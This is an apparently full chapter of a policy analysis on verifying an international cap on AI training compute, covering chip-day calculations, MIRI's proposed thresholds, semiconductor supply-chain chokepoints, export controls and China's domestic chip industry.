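The standard also requires an effective response to violations. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) lists three tests for a treaty: whether the United States and its allies can detect more than a violator can hide, whether verification is good enough given the other parties' record and the consequences of a violation, and whether available remedies would reverse the damage in time. A working paper from Deep Cuts, an arms-control project, describes the response to violations as probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing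 North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples. Drafters of an AI agreement should therefore allow for months of argument between the first sign of a violation and any action.

Military significance is much harder to define in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, or a system that could locate nuclear submarines. Nobody knows how much training would produce either. People will also argue about the threshold for other reasons. According to the foreword to physicist Allan Krass's book on verification, disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all. An official who dislikes a cap on training can insist on a threshold too low for any inspector to check.

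The IAEA uses a more mechanical measure, the "significant quantity". Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, including an allowance for material lost in processing. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon (the conversion time). The 2001 edition gives the same quantities and conversion times, and also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

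| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium metal, or metal uranium enriched to 20% or more | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
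| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, which is about 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the violator has already built the secret plants, had staff practise on substitute materials, and prepared the rest of the bomb. Even so, the goals are loose. A state with 8 kilograms of plutonium metal could make it into bomb parts in ten days, but inspectors would still meet their goal if they took four weeks to discover the loss.

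The IAEA also distinguishes between abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material all at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time until it has enough. An AI developer could likewise use a whole data centre for a forbidden run and finish in weeks, or hide the run among permitted jobs on a few hundred chips and take a year.

### Counting in chip-days

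The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves. Chips spend much of a large run waiting for data from memory or from one another, so 40% is a reasonable figure. An H100 has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. At 40% utilisation it does about 396 trillion a second, or 3.4 × 10^19 a day.

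Dividing 10^26 by that daily figure gives about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could reach that total with 29,000 H100s running for 100 days or 100,000 H100s running for 29 days, as long as the network is good enough for all the chips to work on one job. The table gives how long clusters of different sizes would need.

| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
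| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 750 | 9 hours | 39 days | Over 10 years |
| 29,000 | 15 minutes | 1 day | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

A cluster of 750 H100s is about the size at which the planned US rule would require a licence for an overseas data centre. In under six weeks, its owner could break an agreement that forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, but the cluster is harmless if the agreement only forbids runs above 10^26.

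The drafters can also work backwards from the time needed to detect a forbidden run and respond to it. If inspectors visit every 30 days and governments take another 60 to respond, the run has to last at least 90 days for the response to come in time. Unsupervised clusters could then have no more than about 32,500 H100s if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, or 325 if it is 10^24. This is Nitze's standard expressed as a number of chips. It assumes that inspectors recognise a forbidden run on their first visit, and they may well not.

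A material balance can show that plutonium is missing, but a count of chips can't show that some were used to train a forbidden model, because they are still there afterwards and can return to ordinary work. Inspectors therefore have to account for how the chips' hours were used as well as for the chips themselves.

Small technical assumptions can greatly change estimates of how long a group of chips would take to reach a given amount of compute. H100s run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and a skilled team might reach 50% utilisation. Together, these would let 16 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five. The IAEA assumes a competent violator, and an AI agreement should probably do the same. The agreement should also count newer chips in H100-equivalents, based on their speed. Otherwise, a state could gain compute while staying under a limit on the number of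 chips by buying faster ones.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

A detailed draft for a halt came out in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would set four limits:

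- a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP
- a ban on using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further
- no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility

The ban at 10^24 is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24, so nobody would be allowed to train it again from scratch. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous either, so they set the limit below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 methods, leaving some room for better methods. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries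 already have.

Existing models have a separate limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, which no treaty can recall. The coalition could still stop anyone from improving them much, since extensive further training needs many chips.

The limits of 10^22 FLOP and 16 chips complement each other. On the faster assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so a small laboratory could cross the monitoring threshold without a declared facility, but it would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach the chip limit by accident. Monitoring medium-sized runs would also let the coalition track how quickly training methods were improving. Scher and colleagues kept the 10^22 and 10^24 thresholds in the version they presented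 at a conference in 2026.

The draft is weakest for clusters of a few hundred chips. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They're unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find. On their assumptions about speed, someone with 100 hidden H100s could break the ban in about four months, and someone with 1,000 could do it in 12 days. The draft would meet Nitze's standard only if whistleblowers, sales records and spies found such clusters much faster than satellites and electricity bills could. Scher and colleagues rely on those methods, but can't show in advance that they would work. Unlike Nitze, they also can't tolerate small violations, because they consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a full nuclear war.

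Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals, which would start regulation at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A single server with eight H100s would cross the lowest threshold in less than four days. Some proposals use a second threshold to decide what an international body should operate. Tolga Bilge's would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's would leave training above 10^24 FLOP to a multinational consortium.

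### Why the number goes out of date

The IAEA listed the same significant quantities in 2022 as in 2001 because bombs still need about the same amount of plutonium, but no figure for compute will last that long.

One cause is better algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year, while other estimates from 2025 go as high as a sixtyfold fall. The low estimates mostly measure how efficiently models learn to predict text. The highest compare newer models with older, larger ones that get similar test scores, so they also include gains from better training data and from what developers copy from stronger models. A government worried about a state catching up with today's frontier should take the higher figures seriously, even if they exaggerate progress in algorithms.

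At the threefold rate, requirements fall ninefold in two years. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 1.1 × 10^25. The 29,000 H100s that needed 100 days to train it would need only 11 days, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss the whole run. The 750 H100s that needed over ten years would need 14 months. The largest cluster that leaves governments 90 days would shrink from about 32,500 H100s to 3,600. If requirements really fell sixtyfold each year, 16 H100s could train the model in about seven weeks after two years of such declines.

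Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. If an agreement is reviewed annually, somebody might use such an advance before the reviewers notice it.

Developers have also moved computing work out of the initial training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a training program strengthens whatever led to success. Developers also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question, which is a form of inference. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree on whether a threshold should count only the initial training or also what comes after it. MIRI's draft counts everything that changes the model's parameters, including reinforcement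 learning. This is sensible, but it misses a state that trains nothing and runs a permitted model on ten times as many chips. If a million copies of a permitted model could design weapons or do AI research, the number of chips the state has is what matters, not the compute used in any one training run.

Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running. Once such a model existed, the agreement would also have to control inference, which would be more invasive. In August 2025, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Governments would have to reassess this for the models that exist when they sign.

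Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites. Fifty offices with 15 H100s each would all be under MIRI's limit of 16, but together they would have 750, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days if they worked as well as a single cluster. If slow connections halved their efficiency, they would need 78 days, still much less than the five years that 16 chips would take. MIRI's draft treats sites as one cluster if their owners link them for a joint job, but inspectors would have to discover the link. The draft also makes this kind of training harder by limiting the memory at each unmonitored site, and it restricts research on how to do it.

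A government can compensate for this by lowering the threshold, but only for a while. If requirements fall threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s has to drop to a single H100 in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Eventually the agreement would have to cover home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and think nobody should. They propose restricting research instead, including work on better training methods and more efficient chips. If that worked, the threshold would lose its effectiveness more slowly. But restricting research is much more demanding than counting chips, and inspectors would have to keep track of thousands of researchers who may need only a laptop.

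In an agreement that only requires warning, the threshold should probably rise with the frontier. If it stays fixed as companies train larger models, it will catch more and more ordinary ones, and people will learn little from the notices. The threshold for a cap, by contrast, has to fall, so a single number written into a treaty for both purposes would soon be wrong for at least one of them.

Somebody therefore needs the power to change the threshold. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. This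 seems a reasonable compromise, though either country could block a lower limit just when its own developers were about to cross it.

### Compute and military power

Even an up-to-date threshold may be a poor guide to military power. The link between training compute and ability is only a pattern in past models, and Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers consider compute a weak proxy for risk. It is probably weaker still for military uses. The software that steers a drone or picks out the sound of a submarine may need far less than 10^24 FLOP, as Sastry and colleagues warned of specialised military systems in general, while a much larger model might only write advertisements. Two armies with the same model could get very different results, depending on their sensors, their data and whether their officers trust it.

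Supporters of thresholds reply that the alternatives are worse. Heim and Koessler say that a model's design is hard to quantify and that there is no standard measure of training data quality. Developers can test a model's abilities only after training it, and the tests are unreliable. By contrast, a government can estimate compute before the training run begins. Heim and Koessler want to use it only as an "initial filter" to pick out the models worth examining.

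The IAEA counts plutonium because a country with no plutonium or highly enriched uranium can't make a nuclear weapon, even though eight kilograms of plutonium doesn't give a country a missile, a working design or a trained crew. A compute threshold is useful in the same way when the forbidden act requires that much compute. Training a new frontier model from scratch has required it so far, so a cap on frontier development can reasonably rest on a compute threshold. Running a stolen model or writing targeting software doesn't require that much, so governments that want to limit autonomous drones would do better to count the drones.

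## Measuring how far a bottleneck controls supply

Once a government has decided how much compute matters, it can ask whether controlling a particular facility would keep another state below that amount. Controlling a large share of the market doesn't guarantee this. According to the figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, five large designers of AI chips shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Huawei, the only Chinese company among them, shipped 132,000 of those, or 3%. Even if an international body controlled the other 97%, Huawei's share could fill four clusters of 29,000 H100-equivalents, each of which could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days.

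### What makes a stage a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of supply whose providers are so few and so slow to replace that whoever controls it can limit everything downstream. A provider's share of world output, the usual measure, matters mainly because it determines how much is left to everyone else. That remainder must stay below the significant quantity of compute for as long as other states need to notice a violation and respond. In the earlier example with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, unsupervised clusters could have no more than about 32,500 H100s. At the end of 2025, Huawei was shipping that much capacity about every three weeks.

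The number of independent providers matters too, and two companies under the same government aren't fully independent. Three companies make nearly all HBM. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (Shaik, 2026) attributes Samsung's figure to Counterpoint Research, a market research firm. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so one government could cut off more than 80% of the supply by revenue.

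A customer who loses access needs time to find or build a substitute, then more time to test and approve it. According to Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the lithography race, chipmakers usually spend about a year testing a completely new lithography machine before they order more, then need at least another year to approve it for the layers of a chip. If a rival to ASML delivered its first good machine tomorrow, it would add little to chip output before 2029.

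A stage's control over supply also depends on how much of the final product needs it. Nvidia's large training accelerators all need HBM, so an HBM shortage holds up every one of them. Cutting off a leading fab's machines or materials, however, will also hurt phone makers, who will object.

How soon a cut-off affects production depends on what customers already own. A fab that can't buy photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on, has to stop within months because its stock spoils, but a fab that can't buy another lithography machine can keep using its old ones for many years.

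### The chain, stage by stage

The replacement times in the table are for a well-funded newcomer without help from the current providers. Soha reports the time for EUV machines, which is an estimate for China by the bank UBS. Counterpoint expects major new memory plants to start production only in 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). The share for data centres comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, which covers the end of 2025. The other times are rough estimates.

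| Stage | Main providers | Time to replace them | When a cut-off would limit AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | ASML alone | Over ten years | After about two years |
| EUV mirrors and drive lasers | Zeiss and Trumpf, both German | Probably as long | After about two years, or within months if spare parts stop as well |
| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced AI chips; Samsung and Intel | Five years or more | Within months |
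| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Several years; existing makers' new plants start in 2028 | Within months |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC; also ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung | One to three years | Within weeks |
| Chip design | Nvidia about 65% of capacity shipped, Google about 22% | Two to three years for a good chip, longer for its software | After a year or more |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Five years or more | After several years |
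| Silicon wafers | Five companies, led by Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan | Two to four years | When stocks run out |
| EUV photoresist | A few companies, nearly all Japanese | Two to four years | Within months |
| Data centres | Five American companies own 71% of AI computing capacity | One to two years | At once |

Controlling EUV machines would not be enough to control the supply of AI chips. The machines have only one maker and no equivalent in sight, but chipmakers can produce AI chips without them. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, on which companies trained many of the leading models of 2022 and 2023, without EUV. It used immersion lithography, an older method that prints with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water and has to expose some layers several times. An A100 is a bit less than a third as fast as an H100, so a developer would need about 92,000 of them to match 29,000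 H100s, plus a good deal more electricity. A rich government could afford that. An international body that controlled EUV machines would therefore also have to control immersion machines, which ASML has sold in large numbers for two decades, including to China.

ASML depends on bottlenecks of its own. It has more than 800 suppliers, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and only Trumpf, also German, makes the laser that turns tin droplets into a source of EUV light. ASML builds the rest of the light source in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. International managers at ASML's headquarters in the Netherlands would still need the cooperation of Germany and the United States.

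Packaging shows the difference between a shortage and a chokepoint. In 2023 and 2024 Nvidia couldn't get enough of TSMC's advanced packaging, which probably limited its output more than any shortage of processors did. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in a year, then aimed to double it again. An international body that took over packaging in 2023 because it was scarce would soon have faced competitors, since new packaging lines are much easier to build than new fabs.

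Customers can also switch between HBM makers faster than one might expect with so few companies. SK Hynix's share fell from 58% to 50% in a single quarter, while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%, EconoTimes reports. Controlling SK Hynix alone would therefore give a body much less than half of the control it might expect, although Samsung and Micron couldn't replace all of SK Hynix's output until they had new plants. Controlling all three would give it more control over supply, because ordinary memory makers could convert some of their lines to HBM only after learning to stack the chips reliably.

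Fabs are harder to switch. Samsung and Intel own EUV machines and can make advanced processors, but neither can make a chip designed for TSMC's process without extensive changes to the design. If TSMC refused a customer, that customer would probably need a year or more to redesign its chip, and might then get fewer working chips from each wafer.

In late May 2025 the American government tried to use design software as a chokepoint by telling Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling chip-design programs to China. It lifted the restriction in early July as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its own restrictions on rare-earth exports. The episode showed that China also had a chokepoint to bargain with. Chinese designers could mostly keep using the copies they had already installed, and the restriction was too short to show how much losing updates would have hurt them.

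There are many data centres, but a few companies own most of their AI computing capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the best-known AI developers, together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. An agreement that put only those three companies' clusters under international managers would leave out about three quarters of the world's capacity, much of it in buildings that their owners could switch to training.

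### What a cut-off does to the existing stock

Controls on factories limit how many new chips are made each year, but the chips already in data centres keep working.

The world's stock of AI chips is unusually new. AI compute capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. If that continues, chips that haven't been made yet will provide about 70% of capacity a year from now. Stopping chip production for one year would therefore leave the world with less than a third of the capacity it would otherwise have.

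Stopping sales of EUV machines would have a much smaller effect. ASML had shipped roughly 300 by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) says ASML plans to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, and that its expansion plans imply about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. A ban on all deliveries from January 2027 would leave chipmakers with about 365 machines at the end of that year instead of 450, a reduction of 19%.

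Even this overstates the effect on AI, because AI chips take up only a small part of the machines' time. Suppose a wafer yields 50 working H100 processors and needs 20 EUV exposures. The 4.5 million H100-equivalents that shipped in the last quarter of 2025 would have required 90,000 wafers and 1.8 million exposures. A current machine can expose 230 wafers an hour, or about 300,000 exposures a quarter if it runs 60% of the time. Six machines could have printed all the processors, though the memory would have needed some more. If AI chip output keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will require about 65 machines by the end of 2027 and over 200 by the end of 2028. Chipmakers could keep up with this growth for about two years after the last delivery by taking machines from phone and laptop processors, unless they ran short of other equipment first.

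ASML could speed this up by withholding service as well as new machines. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML earned €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from service and from upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers. If ASML stopped sending spare parts and engineers, output would probably start to fall within months. A body that wanted to control lithography quickly would therefore achieve more by controlling the service contracts than by controlling the assembly of new machines.

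The most extreme form of upstream control is a complete stop in AI chip production, and the example below calculates how much computing capacity would remain after one. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grew 3.3 times in a year, it would reach 66 million by the end of 2026. The example rounds this down to 60 million, then assumes that nobody makes another chip and that owners lose or retire a fixed share of the remaining capacity each year.

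| Capacity lost each year | Left after three years | Left after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 51 million (86%) | 46 million (77%) |
| 10% | 44 million (73%) | 35 million (59%) |
| 20% | 31 million (51%) | 20 million (33%) |
| 30% | 21 million (34%) | 10 million (17%) |

Each cell is the starting stock multiplied by the surviving share once for each year, so losing 10% a year for three years leaves 60 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 44 million.

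The lower rates seem more likely. Companies normally replace working chips because newer ones do more calculations for the same electricity, but after a stop they would have no newer ones to buy. Chips would still break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the job roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, that would be a loss of 8% a year, but many didn't. Owners could also strip broken servers for parts.

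Even in the bottom row, the world would have 10 million H100-equivalents after five years, enough for more than 300 clusters of 29,000, each able to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing needed to a third each year, the owners could lose two thirds of their chips every year and still do the same work. Progress in algorithms might slow without new chips for experiments, but it would have to slow a great deal to change this conclusion.

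The stock of operating chips would also rise before it fell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running. At the end of 2025, about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were probably not yet in operation. If production had stopped then, operating capacity would still have grown by about a quarter as companies installed the chips they had already bought.

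Controlling chip production is therefore a good way to keep future clusters from becoming much larger than today's, but it does little to stop anyone from using existing ones. An agreement that halts training needs control or close inspection of data centres, where a manager can refuse a job the same day. An agreement that limits growth can rely more on fabs, HBM plants and packaging lines. Lithography controls would have most of their effect in the late 2020s and after, so they should start well before that effect is needed.

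### China's parallel chain

All of this assumes a single supply chain, but China is building another. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* names a leading company for most stages. Huawei designs processors, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes them, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes ordinary memory (DRAM).

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its best chips with immersion lithography. Its most advanced product at the end of 2025 was Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor. Kwang and Lee report that the research firm SemiAnalysis compared the processor's performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Three years is a considerable gap for a phone, but a cluster can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them.

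Memory is probably a bigger problem for China at the moment. CXMT had 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Counterpoint thinks CXMT's share could fall further when the Korean companies start supplying HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The three leaders hold so much of the HBM market that no Chinese company can have a significant share. But Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next AI chips would use its own HBM, and CXMT's DRAM plants give China a base for expansion.

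Chinese companies have also started to make immersion machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. The state-owned manufacturer has a target of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Soha, citing Reuters. Soha adds that no chipmaker has confirmed using one in production. ASML sold 45 immersion machines in the third quarter of 2026 alone. UBS expects China to mass-produce them within two to five years.

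Work on EUV is at a much earlier stage. A Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed in October that China is developing its own EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian report. Reuters reported in late 2025 that a secret project had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that it had still made no chips by August 2026. Separately, a start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a light source that it says has 90% Chinese components. Its output is a little over 15 watts, while ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018.

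Langdao Silex promises a commercial light source in three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, noted that an earlier Chinese lithography machine had also made headlines, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Even with a light source, China would still need the mirrors, a stage that positions wafers extremely precisely, and a way to keep everything working together for weeks without stopping.

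China's AI chip supply chain was less independent in 2025 than Huawei's 3% share suggests. That year, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip and found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, apparently from Huawei's existing stocks. Some of the 132,000 H100-equivalents therefore probably depended on parts that China couldn't yet make in comparable quality or number. China's output after those stocks run out will be a better measure of what its own plants can make.

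Governments should therefore apply the chokepoint test to each country separately. ASML, TSMC and the three HBM makers together could limit AI computing in the United States, Europe, Japan or India for years. Their control over China is already only partial, and will weaken as SMIC and CXMT grow. An international body that managed only the non-Chinese plants would bind every country except China, one of the two countries whose rivalry the agreement is meant to contain. The Chinese plants would have to come under whatever arrangement covers the others, even though they are far behind.

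### Who controls the chokepoints now

National export controls already do part of what an international operator would do. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

The United States makes neither EUV machines nor most of the world's advanced chips, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can require a licence for a foreign product if its maker used American software, designs or equipment. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* extended this power over chipmaking tools. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a single American-designed chip can bring a foreign-made tool under the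 rule, and that exporters must presume every tool contains one. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan from part of the package because they had their own controls.

American policy on finished chips has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, but the Trump administration never enforced it. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to be sold to China with case-by-case approval, up to half the volume sold to American customers. That spring, officials discussed a new worldwide scheme. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US mulls new rules for AI chip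 exports*, foreign buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government, while buyers of 200,000 or more might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

BIS's November 2026 rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is narrower. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November. Section 744.24 of the rule keeps the planned licensing threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for overseas data centres that serve companies from China or some 20 other countries under arms embargoes.

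For a chip like the H100, TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. At 16-bit precision, an H100's TPP is about 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or five of its large GB200 racks. The threshold applies to the computing that covered customers can use, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching it.

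BIS adds up capacity across data centres only if they are linked. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers for ten separate jobs and stay under the limit at every one. According to National Law Review, the rule as written also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. Both would be serious gaps in an agreement that limits a country's total computing.

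The rule covers some chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need American authorisation for chips it already owns if it starts using them to serve covered customers. BIS is trying to control installed chips through conditions on their sale, but it has no manager on site who could refuse a job.

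Its legal basis is uncertain too. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. That support suggests BIS believed it needed new legislation. A court might accept BIS's earlier interpretation of its regulations.

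### Keeping chokepoints in allied hands

Supporters of these controls can argue that an international operator would be a step backwards. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can already limit most of the world's supply of advanced chips without asking China or Russia. An international body would give rivals a vote, or at least staff positions. Staff from rival countries would be a particular problem at ASML and TSMC, whose advantage lies largely in what their engineers know, because someone who helps run an EUV factory for five years learns a lot about how to build one. The planners of 1946 wanted their international staff to know as much as anyone about enriching uranium, but a government worried about losing a technical lead would see that expertise as a reason to keep international staff out.

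The controls also seem to have partly worked. Nvidia shipped 22 times as much computing capacity as Huawei at the end of 2025, and China still has no production EUV machine. Ahn suggested to Jo that China may be publicising its prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless, which would mean the restrictions probably hurt China.

The main objection is that denial speeds up substitution. A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML or an American toolmaker has little reason to struggle with an unproven domestic machine. Once it can't buy the foreign machine, or fears that it soon won't be able to, it buys the domestic one and its engineers help fix the faults. The research firm Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for wafer-processing equipment to rise from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028, according to Soha.

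In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened exports to South Korea of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials. South Korea subsidised domestic producers, and its chipmakers turned to other suppliers. Korean companies learned to make high-purity hydrogen fluoride, a gas used for etching and cleaning, so imports from Japan fell sharply and stayed low. Japan kept most of its lead in advanced photoresist, which was harder to copy. By the time it lifted the restrictions in 2023, Japan had lost part of a market and gained very little.

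It is hard to say how much of China's progress is due to the controls. China made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, several years before the main restrictions. It would have tried to replace foreign suppliers anyway, though probably with less urgency and less help from its own chipmakers. The Korean case suggests that cutting off supply speeds up substitution most for products a country is already close to making. By that logic, the controls have probably brought forward Chinese etching tools and immersion machines by some years, and EUV machines by much less.

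The spring proposal would have made even close allies negotiate for large numbers of chips. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that its breadth raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. Allies who expect to be the next targets of such leverage also have reason to look for suppliers outside American control.

For an agreement with China, though, the biggest weakness of national denial is that it binds only one side. American control of Nvidia and Dutch control of ASML can limit Chinese computing, but they give China no assurance about what OpenAI or Google will train next month. China would want something in return for accepting limits on its own fabs and data centres. That could be internationally supervised access to EUV machines or HBM, which are among the few things it can't yet make for itself. If UBS is right,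 access to immersion machines will be worth little to China by about 2031, while access to EUV machines could remain valuable well into the 2030s.

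## Testing whether inspection would be enough

If a facility holds enough compute to matter and controls supply, a government still has to ask whether inspectors there could catch misuse in time, and what else they would learn. Even a government with nothing to hide about its AI training may want to keep secret the air-defence software running in the next hall.

### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

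*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses two ideas from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more that is unrelated to the agreement if integration is high.

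Limiting long-range missiles became much easier once the United States could tell them apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from known launch centres. American analysts could now use satellite photographs to tell them apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

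Anti-satellite weapons became harder to control over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Inspectors could have told a weapon from a repair craft only by examining it closely, which would have exposed a lot of other military and commercial equipment. The superpowers negotiated three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching an agreement.

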